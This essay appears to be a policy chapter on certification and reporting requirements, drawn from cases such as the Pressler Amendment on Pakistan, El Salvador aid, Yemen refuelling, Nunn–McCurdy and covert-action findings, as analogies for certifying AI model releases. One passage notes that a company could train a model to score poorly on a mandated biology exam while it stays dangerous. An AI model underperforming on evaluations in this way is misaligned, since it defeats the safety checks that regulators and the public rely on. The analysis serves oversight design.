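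An AI company's certificate would normally work in the same way, so a chief executive who had signed could still decide against release. Some statutes do compel action, such as one that requires the President to impose sanctions on people who knowingly helped certain countries develop chemical weapons. In a 1995 opinion that Roisman discusses, the Justice Department concluded that a President with sufficient evidence that someone gave such help has a duty to make that finding. A President who wants to avoid imposing sanctions therefore has a reason not to collect the evidence, much like the executive who is better off without a test.

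### A certificate with documents missing

Lawyers can also loosen a certification requirement by interpreting it, even when Congress thought it had written it precisely. The Justice Department's *Presidential Certification Regarding the Provision of Documents to the House of Representatives* (1996) defends a certificate that President Clinton signed during a financial crisis in Mexico. In January 1995 he had announced up to $20 billion in loans and credits for the country. The House of Representatives then asked him for documents in 28 numbered categories. The opening paragraph of its request excluded documents whose release would be "inconsistent with the public interest".

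Congress soon made the request a condition of further aid. Under the Mexican Debt Disclosure Act, the President had to certify that he "has provided the documents described in paragraphs (1) through (28)" of the House's request. The congresswoman who had introduced the request said during the debate that aid would stop unless he supplied "every single document".

The Treasury had advised that the next payment, due in the week of 17 April, could not wait. On 14 April, with Congress in recess, Clinton certified that the executive branch had provided the requested documents, except those whose release would be against the public interest. The White House had withheld communications with foreign leaders and records of its own deliberations, and the CIA had withheld briefings for the President and records of meetings. The Justice Department approved the certificate's wording the same day, and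 the government carried out a currency swap with Mexico on 19 April.

The House's lawyers objected that the Act cited only the numbered paragraphs, not the opening one with its exception. They argued that the President could stop the aid if he did not want to hand over the documents. The Justice Department replied that nobody could apply the numbered paragraphs alone, because only the opening paragraph explained that the request covered the whole executive branch. Without limits from outside those paragraphs, it said, officials would have had to search records going back to the founding of the government. The department also saw no sign that Congress had meant to end the aid, and argued that forcing the President to reveal diplomatic communications would raise serious constitutional doubts.

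The Department was right that the Act could not stand entirely on its own. Its conclusion is less convincing, because Congress had written a separate procedure for classified and privileged documents. Under that procedure, the President had to show them to selected members. The Department read this as evidence that he already had authority to withhold documents from the full House. No court resolved the disagreement, and the two sides later negotiated an agreement about the White House papers.

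The requirement may still have had some effect. In March the administration planned to finish supplying documents by 15 May, and it finished a month earlier. However, it had told House staff on 3 April, before the Act passed, that it expected to be ready by 7 April. The certificate also made clear to any reader that documents were missing. But the aid continued on the basis of a legal interpretation by lawyers who worked for the signer, days before a payment he wanted to make. A company's general counsel could be in the same position as those lawyers just before a release.

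### Who can challenge a false finding

To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing, which roughly means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. An importer who pays an unlawful tariff has such an injury. If a President falsely certifies that a foreign country cooperated against drug trafficking, the main result is that the country receives aid. An American who objects has usually suffered no injury of her own, so a court is unlikely to hear her evidence that the certificate is false.

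Courts also cannot review the President's actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute they use to review the decisions of federal agencies. The Supreme Court held this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) because the Act does not expressly allow such review.

Courts that do hear a case may defer to the President's view of the facts. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court refused to reconsider President Madison's finding that the country was in imminent danger of invasion. It presumed that he had done his duty, which included acting "according to his belief of the facts". Roisman uses this reasoning to support his argument that the President has a duty of honest inquiry, since the court deferred on the assumption that the President would be honest.

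In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered a ban on entry by citizens of several countries. The statute allowed the ban if the President found that their entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The court would not reassess the evidence for that finding, but it relied heavily on a worldwide review that several agencies had carried out first. Courts had blocked two earlier versions of the ban, and Roisman thinks this was probably because no such review had been done. If he is right, pressure from the courts made the administration investigate, although a ban still took effect.

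Kevin Stack, a law professor, argues that courts should more fully review the findings on which a President's statutory powers depend. In *The Reviewability of the President's Statutory Powers* (2009), he describes how existing doctrine keeps courts from examining them. He starts from the principle that officials may act only with legal authority. If Congress grants a power only when certain conditions hold, it is hard to see how a court could decide whether the President has that power without examining his finding that they do. Stack had earlier proposed that courts review presidents and agencies within the same framework.

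Roisman objects that judges developed the law on agencies to govern unelected experts, whereas the President is an elected generalist. That law also leaves out much of what presidents do in military and foreign affairs. Depending on each statute's wording, he would have courts ask either whether the President made the finding properly or whether the condition existed. This works when ordinary evidence can show whether the condition existed. When the statute refers to the national interest, a court under either approach would have little to measure the finding against.

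### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Several disputes about findings reached the courts in President Trump's second term. In October 2025 he called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service, citing violence against immigration officers around Chicago. The statute allows this when the President is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws", or when there is a rebellion or the danger of one. The lower courts examined the facts, and NPR reports that two of them rejected the claim that the protests amounted to a rebellion or the danger of one. The trial judge also discounted officials' sworn statements, partly because they omitted that grand juries had declined to indict three of the people arrested.

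In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court left the deployment blocked for a different reason. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the regular military. This ground for deployment therefore applied only where the President could lawfully use soldiers to execute the laws and was still unable to execute them. The government had not identified a law that let him use soldiers that way in Illinois. The majority expressly left open whether courts may review a President's findings under this or any other statute.

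The dissent and a separate opinion suggest that judges could treat the same finding very differently. Justice Alito thought that the President's declaration was sufficient on its face, and that "unable" should cover a President who faces serious obstacles as well as one who is literally incapable. Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result because the President had not yet made the required finding about the military, but added that the President would have "great discretion" in making it. On that view, the President might fix the problem by signing a better-worded document. Just Security notes that he could also try the Insurrection Act or claim inherent constitutional authority, though the majority's reasoning makes both routes harder.

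In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a statute that gives the President economic powers once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued and won. The court held that a power to "regulate" importation did not include a power to impose tariffs, so it did not need to decide whether trade deficits were an emergency.

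A federal judge in Texas took a similar approach to the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows a President to detain and deport citizens of a hostile nation during a war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". President Trump had proclaimed that a Venezuelan gang was carrying out such an attack. In *J.A.V. v. Trump* (May 2025), the judge declined to examine whether the proclamation's factual claims were true, but ruled against the President because the conduct it described did not meet the Act's definition. The government appealed.

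These cases suggest that the meaning of a predicate is often easier to contest than its truth. A ruling on meaning can stop an action, but it may come late. The lower courts suspended their own tariff rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The government can stop collecting a tariff and may be able to refund it, but a late ruling would not undo the publication of model weights.

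### Agencies and companies

Courts give federal agencies less deference than they give the President. They routinely review agency decisions, and Roisman observes that agencies shape their conduct to survive that review. A court can set aside a decision that ignores important evidence or rests on a false reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived.

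If a government agency certified AI models, a company that was refused a certificate could probably sue, because it would lose revenue. Members of the public exposed to a small additional risk from a wrongly certified model would find it much harder to establish standing. An agency that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have an incentive to approve models. A legislature could reduce this imbalance by giving a state attorney general or another public body the right to challenge a certificate.

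Courts do not owe a private chief executive the deference they give a President. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand internal test results and question her under oath. But a plaintiff needs a legal ground to sue, and the difference between fact and judgement can protect her too. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about the inquiry behind it. An executive who certifies that a model "poses no unreasonable risk" would have a similar defence, unless the legislature excluded it.

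### Precise and broad predicates

A precise condition is easier to enforce. If a law allowed release only when a model scored below 40 per cent on a named biology exam, a court could compare the certificate with the company's records, and the executive who signed it could not defend a false statement by calling it an opinion. But a company could train its model to do badly on that exam while it stayed good at correcting a novice's laboratory mistakes. The exam could also go out of date, and the law would then permit dangerous releases and block harmless ones.

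A standard such as "poses no unreasonable risk" still covers a danger that appears after the law passes. It also lets an executive who wants to release a model sign the certification on little evidence and describe it as her judgement.

A legislature could require both kinds of statement. The head of testing would certify specific facts, such as which tests the company ran, on which version of the model and with what results. The chief executive would separately certify that the remaining risk was acceptable and give her reasons. The company could not release the model without both statements. A false claim about test results could then be disproved, and good results would not excuse the executive from considering other dangers. The list of tests would still need revising as models changed. A legislature might take years to do this, and a company that revised its own list could drop the tests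 its models fail. An agency could revise the list faster than a legislature and more independently than a company, but companies could challenge its revisions in court.

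## Certifications by presidents and defence officials

Between 1985 and 1990, American presidents could send aid to Pakistan only if they certified each year that it did not have a nuclear bomb. Meanwhile, their officials watched Pakistan come closer to building one. The government has since declassified many of the memos those officials wrote, so researchers can compare several of the certificates with what the administration believed at the time.

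### A compromise over Pakistan's bomb

The Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering that the country planned to build a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States began arming the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and in 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to set the nuclear restriction aside for several years. An aid programme worth $3.2 billion ran until September 1987, according to *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan* (Los Angeles Times).

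In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted to bar further aid to Pakistan unless the administration certified that the country neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its supporters in Congress won a weaker version, as *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* (Wilson Center) recounts from declassified records. It became known as the Pressler Amendment, after its co-sponsor Senator Larry Pressler. Reagan signed it on 8 August 1985, according to an extract from Pressler's memoir published by Penguin India.

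The amendment barred aid and military sales to Pakistan unless the president certified in writing, during the same fiscal year, that the country "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would acquire one. The president could not waive either condition.

In *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program* (The Christian Science Monitor), Pressler later described the amendment as a compromise that kept aid flowing. He recalled that some senators had wanted to end all assistance while 120,000 Soviet troops stood on Pakistan's border. Glenn's version would have been very hard to satisfy, because a 1983 State Department memo, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992), had already described a Pakistani weapons programme. Choosing "possess" over "develop" therefore let the president keep signing certifications while the programme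 advanced.

### What counted as possession

Earlier laws had used words such as "manufacturing" and "acquisition", but never "possession", so State Department lawyers had to decide what it meant. According to *The correct narrative on Pressler* (Dawn), they decided that a country possessed a device if it had assembled one or had all the necessary components, even if it kept them in different places, but not if even one essential element was missing.

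Under this reading, Pakistan could not escape the amendment merely by storing the parts separately. But it could enrich uranium to weapons grade, obtain a bomb design and buy most of the components without making the certificate false, as long as one essential element was missing. The president was clearly unable to sign only once American intelligence had established that Pakistan had every element.

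The condition about the effect of aid was even easier to satisfy, because it called for a prediction. Administration officials argued that a Pakistan with good conventional weapons would feel secure enough to do without nuclear ones. New evidence of nuclear work did not refute that argument, and the administration could even cite such evidence as a reason to send more aid.

### The certificates of 1985 and 1986

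Reagan made the first certification in 1985. That December, the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon in early October" with Chinese help. The agency had received similar reports, but an unconfirmed report did not prove that Pakistan had a device.

By June 1986 the evidence was stronger. Kenneth Adelman directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate government body that advised the president. That month he wrote to the White House, in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance*, that Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices. He pointed out that the administration's own definition of possession included having all the elements needed to assemble a device quickly. He also doubted that American aid was reducing the risk. For both reasons, he could not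 see what basis his agency would have for "a convincing statutory certification".

Pakistan had also broken a promise. In 1982 Reagan had given its military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, "red lines" that ruled out assembling or testing a nuclear device, transferring the technology, violating international safeguards, and reprocessing nuclear fuel outside those safeguards. In September 1984 he added a limit of 5 per cent on uranium enrichment, which is enough for reactor fuel but not for a bomb. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that Adelman wanted Reagan's letter to threaten to end aid if Zia exceeded this limit. The letter said only that doing so would have "the same implications" as crossing the other lines, and Zia exceeded the limit anyway.

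The State Department disagreed with Adelman about whether Pakistan possessed a nuclear device. In its briefing book for a visit by Pakistan's prime minister in July 1986, the department warned that Kahuta could produce material for several devices a year, but assessed that Pakistan did not have one. It also called the coming certification "very problematic" unless Pakistan showed some restraint. On 27 October Reagan signed a one-sentence determination that repeated the words of the statute, published as *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986). About a week later a newspaper report, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, said that intelligence considered reliable inside the administration showed Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress towards a weapon.

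These documents show that Reagan accepted the more convenient of two official readings of the evidence, but they do not prove that he signed a statement he knew to be false. The amendment did not specify how sure he had to be, and his one-sentence certificate gave no reasons that a critic in Congress could attack.

Officials had reason to hope that Pakistan would keep denying its programme. According to the Wilson Center, some feared that if Pakistan told them the truth, the administration could no longer certify. Zia had promised not to "embarrass" Reagan, and in early 1987 a senior official warned that he was close to blatantly breaking that promise. The Reagan administration did look for evidence, although a signer can avoid bad news by not looking. American agencies tracked Pakistan's purchases across several countries, and customs officers arrested its buyers. The administration had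 plenty of evidence but chose not to draw the conclusion that would have stopped the aid.

### The debate of 1987

In July 1987 customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman who was trying to buy beryllium, which is used in nuclear weapons, and a special steel for enrichment centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reproduces the memos that followed.

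The arrest made another law relevant, the Solarz Amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to a country that illegally tried to obtain American material for a nuclear weapon. Unlike the Pressler Amendment, it let aid continue until the president found a violation, so officials who wanted aid to continue could ask for more evidence. State Department lawyers asked whether the president could wait for the criminal trial. Representative Stephen Solarz replied that Congress had meant him to act once a violation was more likely than not. The law also allowed a waiver for the "common defense and security". Representative James Leach predicted that the law put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable".

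The State Department did not want a "hasty reaction". In its talking points for Congress, it said that a break with Pakistan would weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviet Union about Afghanistan, and that the talks had reached a critical stage. A year earlier, British and Australian diplomats had suggested that Pakistan would seek its own accommodation over Afghanistan if American aid ended.

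In August, Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that, according to American information, Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. Zia laughed this off and said that the United States would "have to accept my word". But he agreed to further talks about the 5 per cent limit and promised to tighten control of Pakistan's nuclear purchases.

Adelman wanted to delay the certificate to put pressure on Pakistan. On 4 November he proposed holding it back until January. On 21 November, after Secretary of State George Shultz had recommended signing, Adelman made his case to Reagan in *Certification on Pakistan* (1987). He thought a delay would do little harm because aid deliveries would not restart until December in any case. He also asked Reagan to apply the Solarz Amendment, to avoid the impression of "business as usual". He was not asking for a permanent end to aid,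 which his 1986 memo had assumed the administration would not want because of Afghanistan.

Reagan signed the certification on 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy and export offences. He told Congress that aid was "the most effective means" of dissuading Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. Twelve days later, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that Pakistan's buying network could not exist without government "approval, protection, and funding". In January, Reagan formally found that the Solarz Amendment applied and waived it in the same decision.

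Pakistan lost some aid that autumn because of Congress, not the certificate. Congress let the waiver of the older nuclear restriction lapse on 30 September, which temporarily halted new aid commitments. It later renewed the waiver for two and a half years instead of the six that Reagan wanted.

### From the last certificates to the refusal

Reagan signed his last Pakistan certificate on 18 November 1988, in a memorandum to the Secretary of State. Soviet troops were already leaving Afghanistan, and the last left in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed the next certificate on 5 October 1989, in almost the same words Reagan had used three years earlier. Officials later told researchers that they had certified Pakistan in 1989 knowing that it had probably crossed some of the red lines. Crossing them did not prove that Pakistan possessed a device, because a country could exceed the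 enrichment limit and still lack other essential parts.

In October 1990 Bush did not certify. *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid* (The Christian Science Monitor) put the aid at stake at about $500 million, and a Los Angeles Times report (1992) put it at $570 million. The administration reportedly asked Congress to allow six more months of aid, to give Pakistan's next government time to change its policy. Members showed little enthusiasm for the idea, and the aid stopped.

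Later talks showed what would have restored it. Nonproarchive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), a summary of a British government file, describes a meeting with Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official. Pakistan had acted on two American conditions but refused, for domestic political reasons, to destroy its nuclear cores, the pieces of uranium at the centre of a bomb. Bartholomew said that the president could not possibly sign while Pakistan still had them. Because the statement to be certified was precise, both governments at least had a clear idea of what compliance would require.

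The refusal also left 28 F-16 fighters undelivered. Pressler (1995) wrote in *Pakistan and the F-16's* that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them and that American military credits had covered the other 11. He opposed delivering them because they could carry nuclear weapons, and proposed selling them to Taiwan and the Philippines. In 1998 the United States agreed to compensate Pakistan with cash and goods.

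The ban did not stop all aid and arms sales to Pakistan after October 1990. Pressler listed what still reached the country, including money already committed, loans from the Export-Import Bank and aid through private organisations. The State Department's lawyers concluded that the amendment did not cover licences for commercial arms exports, so companies could keep selling spare parts for the F-16s that Pakistan already had.

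By 1995 some senators wanted to relax the amendment. In a speech published by GovInfo, one of them argued that it had clearly "not worked" and punished only one side of a regional arms race. Pressler, defending his own law, replied that the cut-off had led Pakistan to stop producing highly enriched uranium, which $5 billion in aid had failed to do. He conceded that Pakistan could still assemble nuclear weapons. In early 1996 Congress limited the certification requirement to military assistance, with several exceptions, and released most of the equipment ordered before October 1990, though not the F-16s. Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998. The following year Congress let the president waive the amendment without a time limit (Congressional Research Service, 1999).

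### Why the requirement worked in 1990

One explanation is that the amendment began to constrain the president once Pakistan's bomb became undeniable. Bush concluded in 1990 that Pakistan had developed one, and under the lawyers' definition he could not certify a country that had all the parts. His reported request for six more months of aid supports this explanation, because he would not have needed to ask if he had wanted to end the aid anyway. His 1989 certificate also supports it, because he signed it about eight months after the last Soviet soldier left.

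A less flattering explanation is that the Soviet withdrawal made Pakistan less useful to the United States. While Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, Shultz opposed even the short delay that Adelman wanted. By October 1990 Washington had other uses for its money, including eastern Europe and the crisis in the Gulf. Events in 2001 also fit this explanation. The United States needed Pakistan again after the attacks of 11 September, and President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions within two weeks. According to a later Congressional Research Service report, some members of Congress feared that the need for Pakistan's help would again keep the administration from dealing firmly with Pakistan's nuclear activities.

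The timing cannot fully separate the two explanations because, in terms of the risk-threshold formula, the probability that the certificate was false rose while the gain from signing it fell. The Afghan war also continued after the Soviet withdrawal, so Pakistan was still of some use in 1989 and 1990. Separating the explanations would require a year in which Pakistan plainly had a bomb and the United States still depended on Pakistan to fight the Soviet army, and there was no such year.

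The evidence about the bomb probably explains why the refusal came in 1990 and not in 1989. Pakistan's reduced usefulness helps to explain why Congress, which had rescued the aid several times in the 1980s, did not do so again. It also mattered that aid stopped unless somebody acted, because members who disliked the waiver could defeat it by doing nothing. The amendment did change a decision in 1990, since the administration would probably have continued the aid without it, but it took effect too late to keep Pakistan from getting a bomb.

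### El Salvador, Yemen, Iran and overspent weapons

Four other American requirements test different predicates and defaults.

| Requirement | What the signer had to certify | If nobody signed |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador aid law (1981) | The government was making "a concerted and significant effort" on human rights, gaining control of its forces, continuing reforms and committed to elections | Military aid stopped |
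| Yemen refuelling law (2018) | Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were working to end the war, relieve the humanitarian crisis and reduce harm to civilians | Refuelling stopped, unless the Secretary of State used a waiver |
| Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (2015) | Iran was keeping to the nuclear agreement, and sanctions relief was proportionate to its actions and vital to US security | Relief continued, but Congress could use a fast procedure to end it |
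| Nunn–McCurdy Act (1982, later strengthened) | The weapon was essential, had no cheaper acceptable alternative and deserved priority, and its new cost estimate and management were sound | The programme ended |

In El Salvador, the Reagan administration feared that left-wing guerrillas would defeat the army if American aid stopped. On 27 January 1982 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported that soldiers had massacred hundreds of civilians in and around the village of El Mozote the month before. Reagan signed the certification the next day. Embassy staff set out to investigate on 30 January but never reached the village. A few days later Thomas Enders, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, told a House subcommittee that there was no evidence to confirm a systematic massacre. Later investigations, including exhumations, confirmed the massacre, and the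 known victims number nearly a thousand.

The administration certified three more times, in July 1982 and in January and July 1983, helped by a condition that required effort rather than results. When Congress voted to extend the requirement in late 1983, Reagan blocked the bill with a pocket veto, leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourned.

A narrower condition was more successful. For the 1984 fiscal year, Congress withheld 30 per cent of El Salvador's military aid until a court reached a verdict in the 1980 murder of four American churchwomen. Anyone could verify whether this condition had been met. In May 1984 a Salvadoran jury convicted five national guardsmen. Congress withheld aid again in October 1990, after soldiers had killed six Jesuit priests. The Senate voted 74 to 25 to hold back military aid and set conditions for its release, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate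 > Vote 605*.

The Yemen certificate had a waiver that would have let the Secretary of State be candid without ending the refuelling. In August 2018 an air strike by the Saudi-led coalition hit a school bus and killed about 40 children. In September Secretary of State Mike Pompeo nevertheless certified that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were taking "demonstrable actions" to reduce harm to civilians. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that most of his military and regional specialists had advised him not to, because of a lack of progress on civilian casualties. The State Department's legislative staff reportedly warned that refusing to certify could endanger about $2 billion in arms sales to the two countries.

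If that report is right, Pompeo could have kept the refuelling going by using the waiver, but he valued the certificate because it also spared him from admitting that two important customers were doing too little. The United States stopped refuelling coalition aircraft that November without any refusal to certify, after Saudi agents had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and anger at Saudi Arabia had grown in Congress.

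In the case of Iran, by contrast, the president did not want to certify. Donald Trump had campaigned against the nuclear agreement and certified it twice in 2017, reportedly with reluctance. In October 2017 he declined, although international inspectors reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. He could do so because certification also required him to judge that sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate", and he relied mainly on that condition.

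Trump's refusal to certify gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast procedure, but did not itself restore any. Congress did not act within that time. Sanctions relief continued until Trump left the agreement in May 2018, a step that did not depend on the certificate.

Nunn–McCurdy certificates concern weapons whose cost has risen far above plan. A critical breach occurs when the unit cost rises at least 25 per cent above the current baseline or 50 per cent above the original one. Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in 2006, partly because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by adopting a new baseline whenever costs rose. Since 2009 the law has presumed that a programme in critical breach will end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it. In practice a senior official usually signs for the Secretary. That official belongs to the department that wants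 the weapon, and has to weigh money already spent against the gap that cancellation would leave.

Terminations are rare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 47 major programmes with breaches between 1997 and early 2011. At least three of them, or about one in sixteen, ended after a critical breach: a Navy missile defence system in 2001, an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009. The share is higher among programmes that needed a certificate, because some of the 47 had smaller overruns that required only a report.

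Certification can change a programme even when cancellation is unlikely, as it did with the Sentinel missile. Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the United States has kept in silos since the 1970s. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's unit cost had risen by at least 37 per cent. The Pentagon's review then estimated the total cost at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 figure. William LaPlante, the department's head of acquisition, certified the programme in July 2024, but he also withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

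Several of the five conditions were matters of judgement, and the department's view on them was already known. Officials who regard land-based missiles as part of the nuclear deterrent were unlikely to decide that replacing the missiles was inessential. The independent cost estimate was more useful, because it meant the department had to state a much higher price before it could continue.

### What signatures achieved without stopping the action

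Because certifications had to be renewed, opponents had dates to prepare for. Adelman organised his 1986 memo around two such dates, the September deadline for that year's certificate and the expiry of the aid legislation a year later. The first gave him an occasion to propose suspending military sales until a review finished on 30 September, so that Zia would face a choice before Reagan had to sign. The White House did not follow this advice. In El Salvador, the six-month cycle similarly brought a new round of hearings and human-rights reports around each signature.

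Officials had to defend the certificates in public at hearings. Enders had to answer questions about El Mozote, and his testimony became part of the record that later investigators used to judge the administration. In the Pakistan case, the House hearing of July 1987 worried the administration because several members wanted to suspend aid immediately. Congress and the press were also sources of this pressure, so it is hard to say how much the certificate added.

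Recipients also made concessions of mixed quality. In August 1987, Zia's government promised new rules on nuclear purchases. The American embassy soon reported a "roadblock" in obtaining them, although Pakistan later supplied some documents. The White House then cited the promise as one reason to waive the Solarz Amendment. A concession like this can help the signer more than it restrains the recipient. In El Salvador, the American ambassador Deane Hinton told local business leaders in October 1982 that continued killings could cost the country its aid. A certificate due in three months made the threat more credible, but the administration signed that one too.

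Critics inside government gained less from certification than they might have. Adelman and the State Department's Yemen specialists could record their objections in writing, but they could not block certification because the signer did not need their agreement. Their objections became useful mainly to historians and journalists.

### What these cases leave open

These five cases are a poor sample because they are well known for the disputes they caused. If a president never proposes aid to a government because he knows he could not certify it, there is no certificate to study and usually no dispute. The same is true if a foreign army behaves better to avoid a dispute. Nunn–McCurdy programmes can be counted, but the count misses programmes whose managers cut costs early enough to stay below the threshold. The requirements may therefore have prevented more than the record shows. They may also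 have prevented less, because some actions that stopped, such as the refuelling in Yemen, would have stopped anyway.

The signers were also unusual in that none of them faced a fine for a false certificate, and courts were unlikely to examine what they had signed. Their gains were mostly diplomatic or military, and voters or a Congress that shared the goal could excuse a doubtful statement. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a signer who could lose her own money or go to prison would behave. They also provide no evidence about certifiers outside the signer's chain of command, because every certificate came from the administration that had a stake in the outcome.

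## Duties to report or to put a decision in writing

A reporting mandate cannot block an action, so it restrains a decision-maker only if she cares how the readers of her report will respond. A duty to put a decision in writing works similarly, by making the decision harder to deny later. Governments have imposed such duties on secret operations, agreements with other countries and public spending.

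### Findings for covert action

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. In the CIA's early decades, officials often left no document connecting such an operation to the president, so that he could plausibly deny knowing about it. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, but could not establish whether any president had authorised them.

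The Hughes–Ryan Amendment of December 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security. He also had to report each operation to the appropriate congressional committees "in a timely fashion". A president who had made a finding could no longer claim that the CIA had acted without him, and an operation without a finding was unlawful.

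In the finding, the president certified his own operation against a weak standard, since nobody could easily prove that an operation was unimportant. Only his reluctance to take responsibility, or what legislators did with the report, could restrain him. In 1975 the Ford administration briefed congressional committees on its covert support for two factions in Angola's civil war. Newspapers also reported on the operation, and that December the Senate voted to cut off its funds. The vote mattered because the administration needed more money to continue.

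Legislators can also miss information in a report. In 1984 the CIA helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. Its director had mentioned the mining briefly during a long session with the Senate intelligence committee. The committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, complained angrily when he later understood the agency's role.

The Iran–Contra affair showed how officials could evade the requirement altogether. *Executive Power to Provide Material and Financial Support to Foreign Governments* (Craig, 2015) recounts how the Reagan administration covertly arranged arms sales to Iran to free hostages and to fund the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, despite a legal ban on funding them. In November 1985 the CIA helped move a shipment of missiles to Iran without the required finding. The agency's deputy director then insisted on one, and in a document signed on 5 December Reagan approved what officials had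 already done and told the CIA not to notify Congress. His national security adviser later destroyed the signed copy.

Reagan signed another finding in January 1986 for further sales and again instructed that it be kept from Congress. Legislators learned of the sales that November from press reports. Justice Department lawyers then argued that a duty to give "timely" notice left the president almost free to choose when to notify Congress. The December 1985 finding came too late to affect the decision it approved, and secrecy kept it from anyone who might have objected.

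In 1991 Congress prohibited retroactive findings for covert actions. The president must now sign a written finding before the action begins. In an emergency, he can instead record his decision at the time and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. The finding must name the agencies involved and cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. The president must normally notify the intelligence committees before the action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

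The 1991 law also requires the president to find that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, argues that this requirement helps ensure officials have considered alternatives. Outsiders can't easily test the claim, because findings are secret and nobody publishes a list of operations that presidents declined to approve.

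### Reports on international agreements

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Presidents avoid that vote by making executive agreements, which have accounted for well over 90 per cent of American international agreements since the late 1930s. The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress almost every such agreement within 60 days of its taking effect. Some other statutes let Congress reject an agreement before it took effect. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, after which Congress depended mainly on the reports.

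In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith examined how well this worked. They sued the State Department and obtained 5,689 of the one-page memos it had sent to Congress with unclassified agreements, mostly between 1989 and 2017. They compared the memos with three databases of agreements and interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers.

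The State Department's public collection contained only 31 per cent of the agreements described in the memos, while a commercial database contained 83 per cent. Several of the department's own lawyers said they considered the commercial database more reliable. No database had the text of 605 of the agreements. The department had also failed to report classified agreements for at least a couple of years, until one of its lawyers noticed.

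Each memo was supposed to cite the legal authority for its agreement. In a shorter article with the same title, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020) judged that almost one-fifth of the memos cited authorities that offered no plausible support. Those agreements may still have had a sound legal basis. Until 2014, staff who were not lawyers prepared most of the memos, often without legal review, and may have cited the wrong law.

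The lawyers whom Hathaway and colleagues interviewed generally blamed late and missing reports on overwork. At one point in the early 2000s, the responsible office had only two lawyers. Every interviewee who had handled the reports in Congress said there was no time to review them carefully, and none had checked whether a cited law supported an agreement. One congressional lawyer relied on think tanks and advocacy groups to flag important issues, but those groups could not see the memos.

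Officials could also avoid the duty by making an agreement legally non-binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) explain in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that the executive branch did not systematically report these agreements to Congress or disclose them to the public. The best-known example is probably the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, according to Hollis (2026) in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*.

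Partly in response to this research, Congress rewrote the law in December 2022. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report agreements every month, include non-binding ones that could significantly affect foreign policy, and describe the legal authority for each. It must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. The law exempts non-binding agreements made under defence or intelligence authorities, which is a large gap. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026) notes that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by the same three professors.

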